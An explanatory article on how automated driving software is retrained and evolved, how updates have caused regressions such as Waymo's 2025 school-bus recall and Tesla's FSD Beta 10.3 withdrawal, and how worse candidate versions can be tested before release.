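# Evolved self-driving software that can temporarily get worse: the safety risks and how to test updates before release

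## How self-driving software evolves

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle, with or without a person supervising. Waymo's robotaxis drive with nobody at the wheel, while Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) requires a driver to keep watching the road. The maker of an ADS sets its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it may drive.

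Inside that domain, the software repeatedly does three jobs. It perceives its surroundings, using cameras (and on many vehicles radar and lidar, a laser rangefinder) to work out where the road goes and who is on it. It predicts what those road users will do next. Then it plans a path and steers and brakes to follow it. Errors tend to carry over from one step to the next, since a car will not plan around a cyclist it never detected.

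Companies keep changing self-driving software after the vehicles are in use. A changed version that nobody has yet approved for the road is a candidate. A release is a version that the company has approved and installed in vehicles that carry the public or drive among them. Engineers hope that each candidate will perform better than the version it replaces, but some perform worse. A loss of performance, either overall or in one kind of situation, is a regression. Regressions are measured against a baseline, which may be the previous release, a human driver, or the state of the art, meaning the best driving that any system in use has shown. The same candidate can beat one baseline and fall short of another.

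### From road data to a new release

Engineers used to write rules in code for much of a car's driving behaviour. Neural networks have replaced a large part of those rules. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training program sets using examples. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla replaced its hand-written rules with a single network for city driving during 2024 and for highways at the end of September that year. When such a network drives badly at a junction, engineers have to find suitable examples and train it again, because there is no faulty line of code to correct.

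Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, describes how it updates its driving software in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Its cars cover millions of miles a week, and an automated critic (itself a trained model) flags poor driving, as do riders and local residents. Waymo extracts the relevant recordings, uses software to label what is in them, and retrains the models. The retrained models must then pass simulation tests and the company's safety review.

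Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the retraining step. For each flagged event, the company generates a better manoeuvre than the car's and trains the software on it. It also trains the software in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. The company releases a new version only once the safety review "confirms the absence of unreasonable risk". Each car then downloads the file over the air through a mobile network, checks that it is genuine and installs it while parked. A whole fleet's driving can therefore improve or worsen within days.

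Waymo trains large "teacher" models that would not fit in a vehicle, then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them and run in the car. A good score for the teacher therefore does not guarantee that the student will drive well. Waymo has also gradually moved away from specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for reading traffic lights, as Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) recounts. If one network does both jobs, retraining it to read lights better may also change how it detects pedestrians. Waymo keeps a separate validation layer on board that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law, which should stop some of these faults before the car acts on them.

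### Population-based training

None of this is evolution in the strict sense, which needs variation, selection and inheritance. In software, variation comes from mutation, in which a program changes the software, its settings or its training, at random or by search, without an engineer knowing that the change will help. Selection needs a fitness score, a measure of performance that the process uses to keep or discard candidates. Software inherits by copying, which gives it an advantage over animals because a copy starts with everything its parent has learned.

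Population-based training puts these together. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, designed it to choose hyperparameters, the settings that govern training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move after each error. The method runs as follows, with $\theta$ for a network's weights and $h$ for its hyperparameters:

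1. Start a population of networks on the same task, each with its own random weights and hyperparameters.
2. Train each one for a while in the ordinary way, so that $\theta \leftarrow \text{step}(\theta \mid h)$.
3. Score each one on the measure that really matters, $p \leftarrow \text{eval}(\theta)$.
4. If a network scores poorly against the others, overwrite its weights and hyperparameters with those of a stronger one.
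5. Change the copied hyperparameters slightly at random and go on training.
6. At the end, keep the network with the highest $p$.

Jaderberg and colleagues use a toy problem to show why copying weights partway through training is useful. The true score is $1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$, which peaks at 1.2 when both weights, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, are zero. Training can't use that formula, so it maximizes a substitute, $1.2 - (h_0\theta_0^2 + h_1\theta_1^2)$, where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are settings. Two networks start with both weights at 0.9, one with settings (1, 0) and the other with (0, 1). Each reduces only one weight to zero, so both get stuck at a true score of about 0.4. If one network copies the other's partly trained weights and continues under different settings, it can shrink both weights.

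In 2019 DeepMind and Waymo tried the method on a real driving component, a network that draws boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in sensor data (Chen, 2019, *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars*). They aimed to keep recall (the share of pedestrians present that the network finds) above 99% while reducing false positives (detections of pedestrians who are not there). Using hundreds of machines, the system scored every network in the population every 15 minutes and replaced weak networks with mutated copies of strong ones. The scores were based on examples the networks had not trained on, and the team kept a third set, used in neither training nor competition, for the final check.

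The winning networks produced 24% fewer false positives than the hand-tuned equivalent, kept recall high, and needed half the training time and computing resources of Waymo's previous network. Chen also reports that the method favours whichever networks are ahead at the moment, so it can eliminate one whose settings would have produced better results later. The team responded by dividing the population into "niches", with networks competing only within their own niche, and by giving unusual networks a bonus. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) also criticises the method for favouring short-term improvement, and adds that a good hand-tuned learning-rate schedule can outperform it.

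The mutations in this experiment changed training settings inside a data centre. No car drove with a randomly altered network, and a bad mutation only wasted some computing time. The 99% recall floor can still hide a regression, because it is an average. In a test set of 10,000 pedestrians, two networks can each miss 100 people without missing the same ones. If the old network missed distant pedestrians and the new one misses people in wheelchairs, the new one is worse at detecting wheelchair users even though recall is the same. Waymo's cars detect pedestrians with several networks and other methods, which limits the harm if one of them fails.

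Waymo later used population-based training on many of its models, according to Chen. Waymo (2020) also reported a variant that mutates how a program distorts lidar recordings to make extra training examples. With it, a detection network needed as little as a tenth of the labelled data. Waymo's *AutoML* (2019) documented a different kind of automated search whose results reached the cars. A program tried hundreds of network designs, and the company installed three of the resulting networks on its vehicles. A follow-up search tried more than 10,000 designs using strategies such as random search and reinforcement learning, neither of which has to breed new designs from old ones. In each case, the search ended before any resulting network was installed on a car, and the installed networks were fixed.

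### Evolving the training scenarios

More recent work mutates the training material instead of the training settings. In *Lamarck's Driving School* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each candidate combines a driving policy, the network that turns sensor readings into steering and speed, with a description of the scenarios it will train on. The description covers lane layout, traffic density, starting speeds and how close vehicles come to colliding, among other features. Mutation and crossover (mixing two parents) change only the description. The policy learns by reinforcement learning, and its descendants inherit what it learned. The method is named after the naturalist Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on what they acquire during life.

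The search ran for 12 generations of ten candidates. Each generation had four clones, three candidates produced by crossover and three by mutation. The candidates trained on 400 recorded Waymo traffic scenes and about 2,200 computer-generated variants of them. Each candidate trained for 25,000 steps in the simulator MetaDrive, and its performance on a separate set of 100 scenarios then determined whether it became a parent. The final test used 100 held-out scenes from Waymo's data and 83 from nuScenes, another public dataset.

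The fitness score runs from 0 to 100:

$$F = 40 + 0.36\,S_W - 0.15\,C_W - 0.09\,R_W + 0.24\,S_N - 0.10\,C_N - 0.06\,R_N$$

Here $S$, $C$ and $R$ are the percentages of runs in which the car succeeded, collided or left the road, and the subscripts mark the Waymo and nuScenes scenes. These are the main results on the final test:

| Training material | Score | Waymo success | Waymo collisions | nuScenes success | nuScenes collisions |
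|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic, unaltered | 78.62 | 79.60% | 18.20% | 65.54% | 22.17% |
| Fixed schedule distilled from the search | 82.71 | 85.40% | 13.20% | 69.16% | 21.93% |
| Best evolved candidate | 83.98 | 82.00% | 16.00% | 78.31% | 13.25% |
| Random scenario mixes | 71.78 | 70.00% | 17.00% | 56.63% | 25.30% |

Ye and colleagues measure the gain as a reduction in "performance loss", the distance from a perfect score of 100. The best evolved candidate lowered the loss from 21.38 to 16.02, a 25.07% reduction. It came from a single search with one random seed, so nobody knows how much of the gain a repeat would reproduce. The evidence is stronger for the distilled schedule, which averages the most successful scenario mixes into six fixed stages. The researchers trained five fresh policies on this schedule, which lowered the loss by 19.13% on average. Each policy took 300,000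 training steps, against 3 million for the full search.

The best evolved candidate has the highest score in the table, yet on the Waymo scenes it collided more often than policies trained on the distilled schedule. Its gains on nuScenes outweighed those collisions in the score. The formula can even raise a candidate's score when it crashes more often. Suppose that three in every hundred Waymo runs used to end with neither success nor an accident, and that a new candidate turns one of them into a success and two into collisions. Its score rises by 0.36 for the success and falls by 0.30 for the collisions, so a process that selects on this score will keep the candidate.

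Candidates can diverge within a single generation. The researchers took three policies from the same parent, each trained for one generation on a different mix of scenarios, and put them in the same traffic situation. One accepted a narrow gap and hit another vehicle. Another avoided the vehicle but steered back too hard and left the road. The third slowed early and got through. The researchers do not claim to know which feature of the training mix made the difference. These results all come from a simulator, and a system that collides in 16 of 100 test scenes is far from ready for public roads.

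Other groups have evolved other parts of the driving software, also in simulation. *Robust Evolutionary Multi-Objective Network Architecture Search for Reinforcement Learning (EMNAS-RL)* (Acharya Adde, Gianzina and colleagues, 2025), from Volkswagen, evolved network designs for driving on a three-lane oval track. The best design earned 4% more reward than the hand-set one. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to mutate and combine the reward functions that define good driving, while people judged short clips of the results. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to evolving a controller's code directly. Its evolved programs earned less average reward than neural networks, but an engineer can read them.

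### How much of the software on the road has "evolved"

Self-driving software does not evolve much in the biological sense. There is good evidence that evolutionary search has tuned the training of some Waymo networks. Waymo's 2025 and 2026 descriptions of its development process don't mention such a search, though the company may still use it. Evolutionary search is certainly used in other industrial software. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, takes an existing algorithm and a goal and searches for better code. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that algorithms AlphaEvolve optimised now run across critical parts of Google's infrastructure. There is no public sign yet that driving software uses its output.

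Most of what people call evolution in this industry is retraining on fleet data. Engineers choose the new examples because they expect them to help, so the change is not a mutation, even though nobody can predict in detail how it will affect the network. Engineers also make direct edits, which are a separate kind of change, such as adding a rule, correcting a map or speeding up a piece of code. One release can contain several kinds of change. Tesla's version 14.3 was due to bring a much larger network and more reinforcement learning, according to Quartz. The S&P Global AutoTechInsight headline *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* suggests that the same update also included a software rewrite (MLIR is a toolkit for building compilers).

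Research papers also use "evolving" loosely. *EvoAD* (2026) presents a "self-evolving" driving system that raised its score on a standard benchmark from 88.3 to 93.4 by re-ranking possible paths and reusing stored feedback on its earlier choices over five rounds. Whoever approves an update should therefore ask what changed and how, regardless of what the update is called.

All of these methods routinely produce worse candidates. A search generates them by design, retraining produces them by accident, and an engineer's edit can produce one through an ordinary bug. A worse candidate can't hurt anyone while it stays in a data centre, but some have reached the road, where they have exposure, meaning the miles or encounters during which they could harm people.

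## How an update makes driving worse, with recorded cases

An update can make a car drive worse even if it improves the part engineers worked on. The new part may interact badly with an old one, or retraining may make a network lose an ability it had. Some updates fail only on certain hardware, or when the hardware is in a certain state. If a person supervises the car, an update can also change its behaviour in places where the driver has learned to trust it.

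### When a better part makes a worse system

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, asked whether improving one network could harm the system around it. They built a small detection system, of the kind a self-driving car might use, that takes pictures from two cameras mounted side by side. A first network estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right images. Software converts disparity $d$ into depth using $\text{depth} = C/d$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the cameras. Two more networks use the depth to find cars and pedestrians.

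The formula makes the depth of distant objects very sensitive to small errors in disparity. Suppose $C$ is 500, with disparity in pixels and depth in metres. An object with a disparity of 50 is 10 metres away, and if the network underestimates the disparity by one pixel, the calculated depth is 10.2 metres. An object with a disparity of 5 is 100 metres away, and the same error gives a depth of 125 metres.

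The researchers trained two versions of the first network. One learned to minimise errors in depth, which made it concentrate on distant objects, and the other learned to minimise errors in disparity, which favours nearby ones. The team judged this network by its average disparity error, and the second version scored better, at 1.21 against 1.28. But even after they retrained the detectors to work with the second version, car detection fell from 39.91 to 38.75 on a 100-point scale that rewards finding cars without raising false alarms. With another detector design, it fell from 33.64 to 32.78. Most of the cars were fairly far away, where the second version was less accurate.

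With the new depth network, the score of one of the two pedestrian detectors dropped from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth estimates were more accurate. Wu and colleagues think the detector had trouble learning what a person looks like because its training examples included distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, switching to the new depth network raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20. The new network was therefore better for detecting nearby pedestrians, but this detector benefited only after the researchers changed its training data.

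An update can also make driving worse by correcting one of two errors that cancelled each other out. In a simplified example from the same paper, two networks make opposite mistakes and a third has learned to combine their outputs correctly. If engineers then perfect one of the first two, the third does worse. Similarly, a car's detector might place cyclists half a metre too close, and engineers may have tuned the planner to accept a smaller measured gap to compensate. Once they corrected the detector, the car would pass cyclists half a metre closer than before.

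### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo had a fault of this type in 2025, when a new prediction method triggered an older rule. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo explained the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

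The cars already had features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had not caused the problem before. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car stopping for a school bus could wrongly register that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then drive on to clear the path while the bus's stop arm was still out.

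Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. The first event that Waymo later traced to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and passed it before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a ticket. TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report about a Waymo car that failed to stay stopped for a bus in Atlanta, also on 22 September.

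In October, Waymo's engineers found why its cars were passing stopped school buses more often. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a hotfix, an urgent correction outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board decided to conduct a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the hotfix. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, dated from 25 September to 14 November, and of no collisions.

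The faulty version was therefore in wide use for about two months. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at roughly 2 million miles a week, according to TTNews, or about 18 million miles over that period. Very few of those miles involved a stopped school bus. The number of stopped buses the cars met would measure exposure better, but the recall report does not give it.

In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo, lawyers for Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo counted 12 violations, so at least seven of the 19 are missing from its count. Some may have happened before the August release reached most cars, and others may have had a different cause.

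The letter also includes a complaint that five violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates all 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, and Waymo didn't finish installing the hotfix until 17 November. Some or all of the five cars may therefore still have been running the old software, which makes these violations weaker evidence against the hotfix. If they were, Waymo gave its assurance too early, since installation had only begun on 5 November.

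Later violations are harder to dismiss. School Transportation News reported that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the district had issued 25 tickets by March, though no Waymo car had struck a child in Austin.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, is examining these incidents. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one from 12 January, in which an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This doesn't look like the September fault, because the car stopped correctly and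 moved only after the assistant's wrong answer. The NTSB is also investigating a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route, and it has not yet determined a cause for either.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports Waymo's statement that its November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Given how many other vehicles passed the bus, that could be true even if Waymo's cars still broke the law fairly often.

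In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the 2025 update had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. In Austin most of the violations up to March came before the remedy, so NHTSA is presumably also counting later incidents or other cities. The August 2025 release almost certainly caused a regression, since Waymo says so itself. It is still unclear how much of the problem the hotfix removed.

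### Retraining and forgetting

The school-bus fault occurred only when two parts of the software interacted, but retraining can also damage a single network. Adjusting the network's weights to suit new examples may undo what made it good at older ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, compared updates with a planner already in service. They used two research planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, which receive the positions of surrounding road users and produce a path for the car. They updated each planner on recorded traffic from nuPlan, a public collection of real drives. Each planner trained on seven groups of scenes, such as "follow-lead" and "wait-ped", one after another.

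They compared four ways of updating:

- Retrain all the weights.
- Freeze the original network and train only small added modules, called adapters.
- Train adapters, and mix in up to 512 stored examples from each earlier group (replay).
- Train adapters, but restrict the changes to directions that matter little for earlier groups (projection).

The researchers ran each method three times on each planner, for 24 runs in total. Two of the three runs used the same group order with different random seeds, and the third reversed the order. The researchers then tested the updated planners in 20-second simulated scenarios. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that a planner's choices affect what happens next. These results are from each method's first run, on 56 scenarios. The original PlanTF passed 32 of them and the original Diffusion Planner passed 48.

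| Planner | Update method | Score before | Score after | Scenarios newly failed | Scenarios newly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | All weights | 0.528 | 0.258 | 19 | 4 |
| PlanTF | Adapters | 0.528 | 0.378 | 12 | 4 |
| PlanTF | Adapters and replay | 0.528 | 0.454 | 9 | 5 |
| PlanTF | Adapters and projection | 0.528 | 0.406 | 9 | 3 |
| Diffusion Planner | All weights | 0.823 | 0.538 | 14 | 3 |
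| Diffusion Planner | Adapters | 0.823 | 0.318 | 28 | 2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Adapters and replay | 0.823 | 0.828 | 1 | 2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Adapters and projection | 0.823 | 0.832 | 1 | 3 |

None of the 24 runs measurably improved on the planner in service. A test on 56 scenarios can only reveal fairly large changes, so the last two rows of the table don't show that replay and projection are harmless. The researchers also tested the table's eight planners on 630 scenarios, and all eight scored below the originals. Diffusion Planner with replay scored 0.820, down from 0.851 before the update.

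Training on a single group of scenes caused most of the damage to Diffusion Planner. When the version with plain adapters trained on the group named "stationary", its average path error on the other six groups rose by 8.22 metres. Replay prevented nearly all of this increase if the planner had already trained on other groups and could replay examples from them. If it trained on "stationary" first, it had no earlier examples to replay, and its performance still collapsed.

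Forgetting between one group and the next explains only part of the loss. The researchers also trained on all seven groups at once, which is closer to what a company can do if it keeps its old recordings. Diffusion Planner with adapters then scored 0.822, compared with 0.318 when it trained on the groups one after another. But even under these conditions, the most favorable in the study, no run improved on the original planner.

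Here too, many individual results changed even though the average barely did. Li and colleagues tested the PlanTF runs on each group just after training on it, and again at the end. Over 576 comparisons, the planners went from pass to fail 116 times and from fail to pass 117 times. Some of these changes are due to chance, because two runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. A safety reviewer should therefore measure how much two training runs of the same update differ before blaming the update for every new failure.

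Simpler tests can miss the loss completely. Open-loop testing compares the planner's path with the human driver's path in a recording, so the planner's mistakes don't affect the situations it faces next. On this measure, six of the 12 final PlanTF versions were better than the planner in service, although all 12 were worse in closed loop.

Networks that predict other road users' movements also forget. *H2C* (2025) trained such a network on new examples together with a small selection of earlier ones, which reduced forgetting by 22.71% on average but left most of it in place.

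All this evidence comes from research networks. PlanTF has about 2 million weights and Diffusion Planner about 6 million. Nobody outside the companies knows how well the results carry over to commercial systems. Outsiders would also find it hard to recognise forgetting, because a recall report describes what a car did wrong but need not explain how training produced the behaviour.

### Faults that depend on the hardware

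Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla released FSD Beta 10.3 to the limited group of customers testing its Full Self-Driving software, then withdrew it within a day. Some cars had begun to give false warnings of imminent collisions, and some had braked unnecessarily.

Tesla gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). In Sentry Mode, which guards a parked car, and in Summon Standby Mode, one of the car computer's two chips sleeps to save power. The new software could disrupt communication between the chips when the car woke from either mode. The neural networks that process video on the affected chip then ran less consistently and sometimes gave other vehicles a negative velocity. A vehicle ahead could therefore seem to be coming towards the Tesla, which would explain the warnings and the braking.

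So whether a car had the fault depended on what it had been doing before the drive. An engineer who tested the software on an office computer, or in a car with both chips already awake, could easily have missed the fault.

Customers began reporting false alarms on Sunday morning. Within hours Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it, and returned some of the others to an earlier version. It also switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking on affected cars. This stopped the false braking but left those cars without automatic emergency braking until the corrected version arrived. By Sunday evening the engineers had reproduced the fault and written a correction. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday. The recall report lists 11,704 cars, while a later listing, Justia's *TESLA MODEL Y 2021*, gives 11,728. Tesla knew of no crashes or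 injuries.

This is a clear regression, since Tesla says the release introduced the fault. It was an ordinary software bug with no retraining involved, so better training data would not have prevented it.

### What a supervising driver has learned to expect

People who supervise an automated system learn where it makes mistakes, so they watch closely there and relax elsewhere. An update can change where the mistakes happen, so supervisors may be relaxed when one occurs.

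Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous errors in a million miles, nearly all at roundabouts. Its drivers know this and correct 95 of them. A new version makes only 50 errors over the same distance, but they happen when the car merges onto a motorway, where the old version was reliable. The drivers aren't ready for these errors and correct only 30, so the number left uncorrected rises from 5 to 20. A company that tested the software without its drivers would see only the drop from 100 errors to 50.

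Wu and colleagues cite *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, in which Bansal and colleagues studied how people who work with a system can do worse after the system improves. That research was not about drivers, and direct measurements of how drivers adapt to a new version are hard to find, although companies such as Tesla regularly update supervised systems.

A series of parking accidents in China shows how this kind of trust builds up. In *Xiaomi SU7 Owners Report Parking System Bug* (Xiao, 2024), Sun Peng, who owned one of these electric cars, said he had used automatic parking in the same spot more than a hundred times since April. After that many uneventful parkings, a driver has little reason to keep a foot ready over the brake. Xiaomi updated the car's software on 30 October 2024. Automatic parking worked more than ten times after the update, then caused a collision on 14 November that cost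 12,000 yuan (about $1,655) to repair. Other owners across China had parking failures on the same day, and about 70 of them joined an online group.

It's doubtful whether the October update was to blame. *Xiaomi announces first SU7 recall over parking assist glitch* (McDee, 2025) reports that Xiaomi recalled 30,931 cars after 255 complaints and attributed the problem to an occasional malfunction in a cloud service that supports parking. *Xiaomi EV recalls over 30,000 SU7 EVs via OTA update* (Monika) summarises the Chinese market regulator's notice, which describes a software flaw that could put the system's timing out of sync and impair its detection of stationary obstacles. Neither account mentions the October update. Parking worked normally for two weeks and then failed across the country on one day, which fits a cloud fault better than a bad release. The recall covered only the standard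 edition, but neither explanation attributes this to a difference in hardware.

### Freeway construction zones, an older weakness

In 2026 Waymo recalled its cars for driving into closed freeway lanes. The evidence does not support attributing this to a bad update like the one in the school-bus case.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases of Waymo cars entering construction zones. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled planned closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June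 and started to resume freeway service on 25 June.

The construction-zone recall covers 3,871 vehicles and software going back to 17 March 2022. The school-bus recall, by contrast, starts with the release in which the behaviour first appeared. Waymo evidently regarded the construction-zone problem as a weakness its driving system had had for years. A release may have made it worse, or the cars may have met more construction as they drove more on freeways. The recall report doesn't give the rate of construction-zone entries per mile for each version, so there is no way to tell.

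The right fix depends on whether the update introduced the fault. If Waymo had returned its cars to the release before August 2025, the new school-bus behaviour should have stopped. Going back to an older release in May 2026 would not have solved the construction-zone problem, because the recall covered the older releases too.

The June remedy was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, give those zones more weight against other hazards, and slow down when uncertain. Waymo also improved how it tracks planned closures and allowed remote assistants to do more if a car entered one. The cars still had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

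California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes two events the department cited. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Before it lifts the restriction, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

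Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November. It reported no collisions or injuries from those events.

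The other recall, which concerns people directing traffic by hand, involved a collision. Claims Journal reports that a car was following a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software to address this on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

The autumn incidents show that the June remedy was incomplete, but not that it made the cars worse. Establishing that would require comparing how often the cars entered closed lanes before and after June, adjusted for how much freeway construction they met.

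### What recall records leave out

Recall reports cover only software that reached the road. If a company trains 50 candidates, finds regressions in 49 and releases the last one, the public record contains nothing about the 49. The record would look the same if the company had tested only one candidate and been lucky. So outsiders can't use recall reports to work out what share of regressions a company catches before release, which is what they would most want to know about its testing.

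Recorded cases also over-represent faults that someone is in a position to see. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm, and the district sends a ticket to the registered owner. Investigators therefore had a count of violations that did not come from Waymo. If an update made cars follow cyclists a little too closely, no camera would be there to record it, and the change might show up only after a long time, as a slightly higher crash rate.

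The explanations in these reports come from the manufacturers, who have the data but also an interest in how the fault looks. Waymo's account of the school-bus fault is detailed and admits that its own release was responsible. In its first construction-zone report, the cause field is blank, but there is a short explanation in the description of the defect. To judge how well either Waymo or Tesla catches bad updates, outsiders would need to know how many candidate updates the company rejected and what was wrong with them.

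## Where worse versions can be tried without endangering people

A search that immediately discards every worse candidate can miss improvements, although a company has good reason to reject such candidates. Suppose the current software has a fitness score of 10. Change A or change B alone lowers the score to 9, but both together raise it to 12. A search that tries one change at a time and accepts only improvements will reject both and stay at 10. A search that keeps an archive of earlier candidates, including slightly worse ones, can store the version with A, add B later and reach 12.

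The detector and planner in the earlier example, which have opposite errors about cyclists, could produce this pattern. If engineers correct only the detector, the car passes cyclists too closely. If they correct only the planner, the car swings out too far or waits behind a cyclist it could safely pass. Correcting both could make the car drive better than before, for instance if the two errors had cancelled out by day but not at night.

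If A and B did not interact, their effects would add up and together they would score 8. The other 4 points come from the interaction, which biologists call epistasis. *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution*, a dissertation on evolving ordinary software, describes such searches using a fitness landscape. Each possible version is a point on a map, its score is the height of the ground, and its neighbours are the versions one mutation away. The more the parts interact, the more rugged the landscape becomes, and a search that only climbs can get stuck on a low peak.

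### When it helps to accept a loss

Whether to accept a loss depends on how wide and how deep the dip is. A search that never accepts a loss can still cross a dip if it makes all the necessary changes in one jump. Suppose the software has 100 settings and each mutation changes every setting with a probability of 1 in 100. The chance of changing exactly the $k$ settings that matter is

$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{99}{100}\right)^{100-k}$$

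The chance is about 1 in 27,000 for two settings and about 1 in 260 million for four. This kind of search therefore fails on wide dips, even if they are shallow.

Simulated annealing, a common search method, accepts a candidate that scores $d$ points lower with probability $e^{-d/T}$. Engineers choose $T$ and usually reduce it as the search goes on. With $T = 1$, the search accepts a 1-point loss 37% of the time and a 10-point loss about once in 22,000 times. It can pass through many slightly worse candidates to reach a better one, but it usually can't get there if the candidates in between are much worse. Accepting worse candidates therefore helps most when a gain needs several changes and each lowers the score only slightly.

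A search can sometimes improve a program without ever accepting a lower score. The dissertation found that small random changes to real programs often leave them working, and that a chain of such changes can lead to a very different program that still works. A search can therefore move among versions with equal scores until it finds one that a single further change will improve. In a car, however, versions with equal scores may drive differently, just as two detection networks with 99% recall may miss different pedestrians.

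Population-based training has a related problem because it can discard slow starters, which Chen calls "late-bloomers", before they improve. These networks need not get worse at any point. Besides niches, Chen suggests training a larger population, which takes more computing power but lets more late-bloomers survive.

### Keeping the loss inside the search

The public never has to ride in the version that scores 9. The search can use it in a data centre to build the version that scores 12, and the company can release only that one. But the company has to release changes A and B together. If one team owns the detector and another the planner, and each ships its change when it is ready, the public will ride in the version that scores 9 until the other team ships.

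The company also has to compare the versions fairly. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, discuss this problem for AI systems that help to improve themselves. They use "evolutionary safety" for the study of how safety properties survive, weaken or recover as a system builds on its own earlier improvements. They distinguish candidates from accepted updates, which become part of the system that later versions build on. To judge an accepted update, they compare the risk of a particular harm before and after it:

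$$\Delta r = r(S_{\text{new}}; J^{*}, E^{*}) - r(S_{\text{old}}; J^{*}, E^{*})$$

Here $S$ is the version, $r$ is the measured risk, $J^{*}$ is the evaluation method and $E^{*}$ is the test environment. A positive result means that the measured risk has risen. The asterisks mean that the method and environment are the same for both versions. If a company changes its simulator, it should therefore test the old release again, because a 12 on the new simulator may not be comparable to a 10 on the old one.

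Gong and colleagues also recommend tracking risk over a series of updates (a trajectory) and through everything derived from a version (a lineage). This matters here because the version that scored 12 descends from one that scored 9 and may have inherited a fault that the score does not measure. Deleting the earlier version would not remove that fault from the later one, and a smaller student network trained to imitate the later version could learn it too. Most of the paper's examples involve software agents, so its framework still needs testing on driving software.

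All of this assumes that the 12 really is better, but simulators leave out things found on real roads. Shuo Feng, a researcher quoted by Tsinghua University, says that a simulation is only as accurate as the real-world data behind it. Collecting enough data on hazards would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of kilometres of driving per test vehicle. In 2023, Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported a method that speeds up safety testing by up to 100,000 times. Faster testing helps with hazards that engineers know how to simulate, but not with ones they have never thought of.

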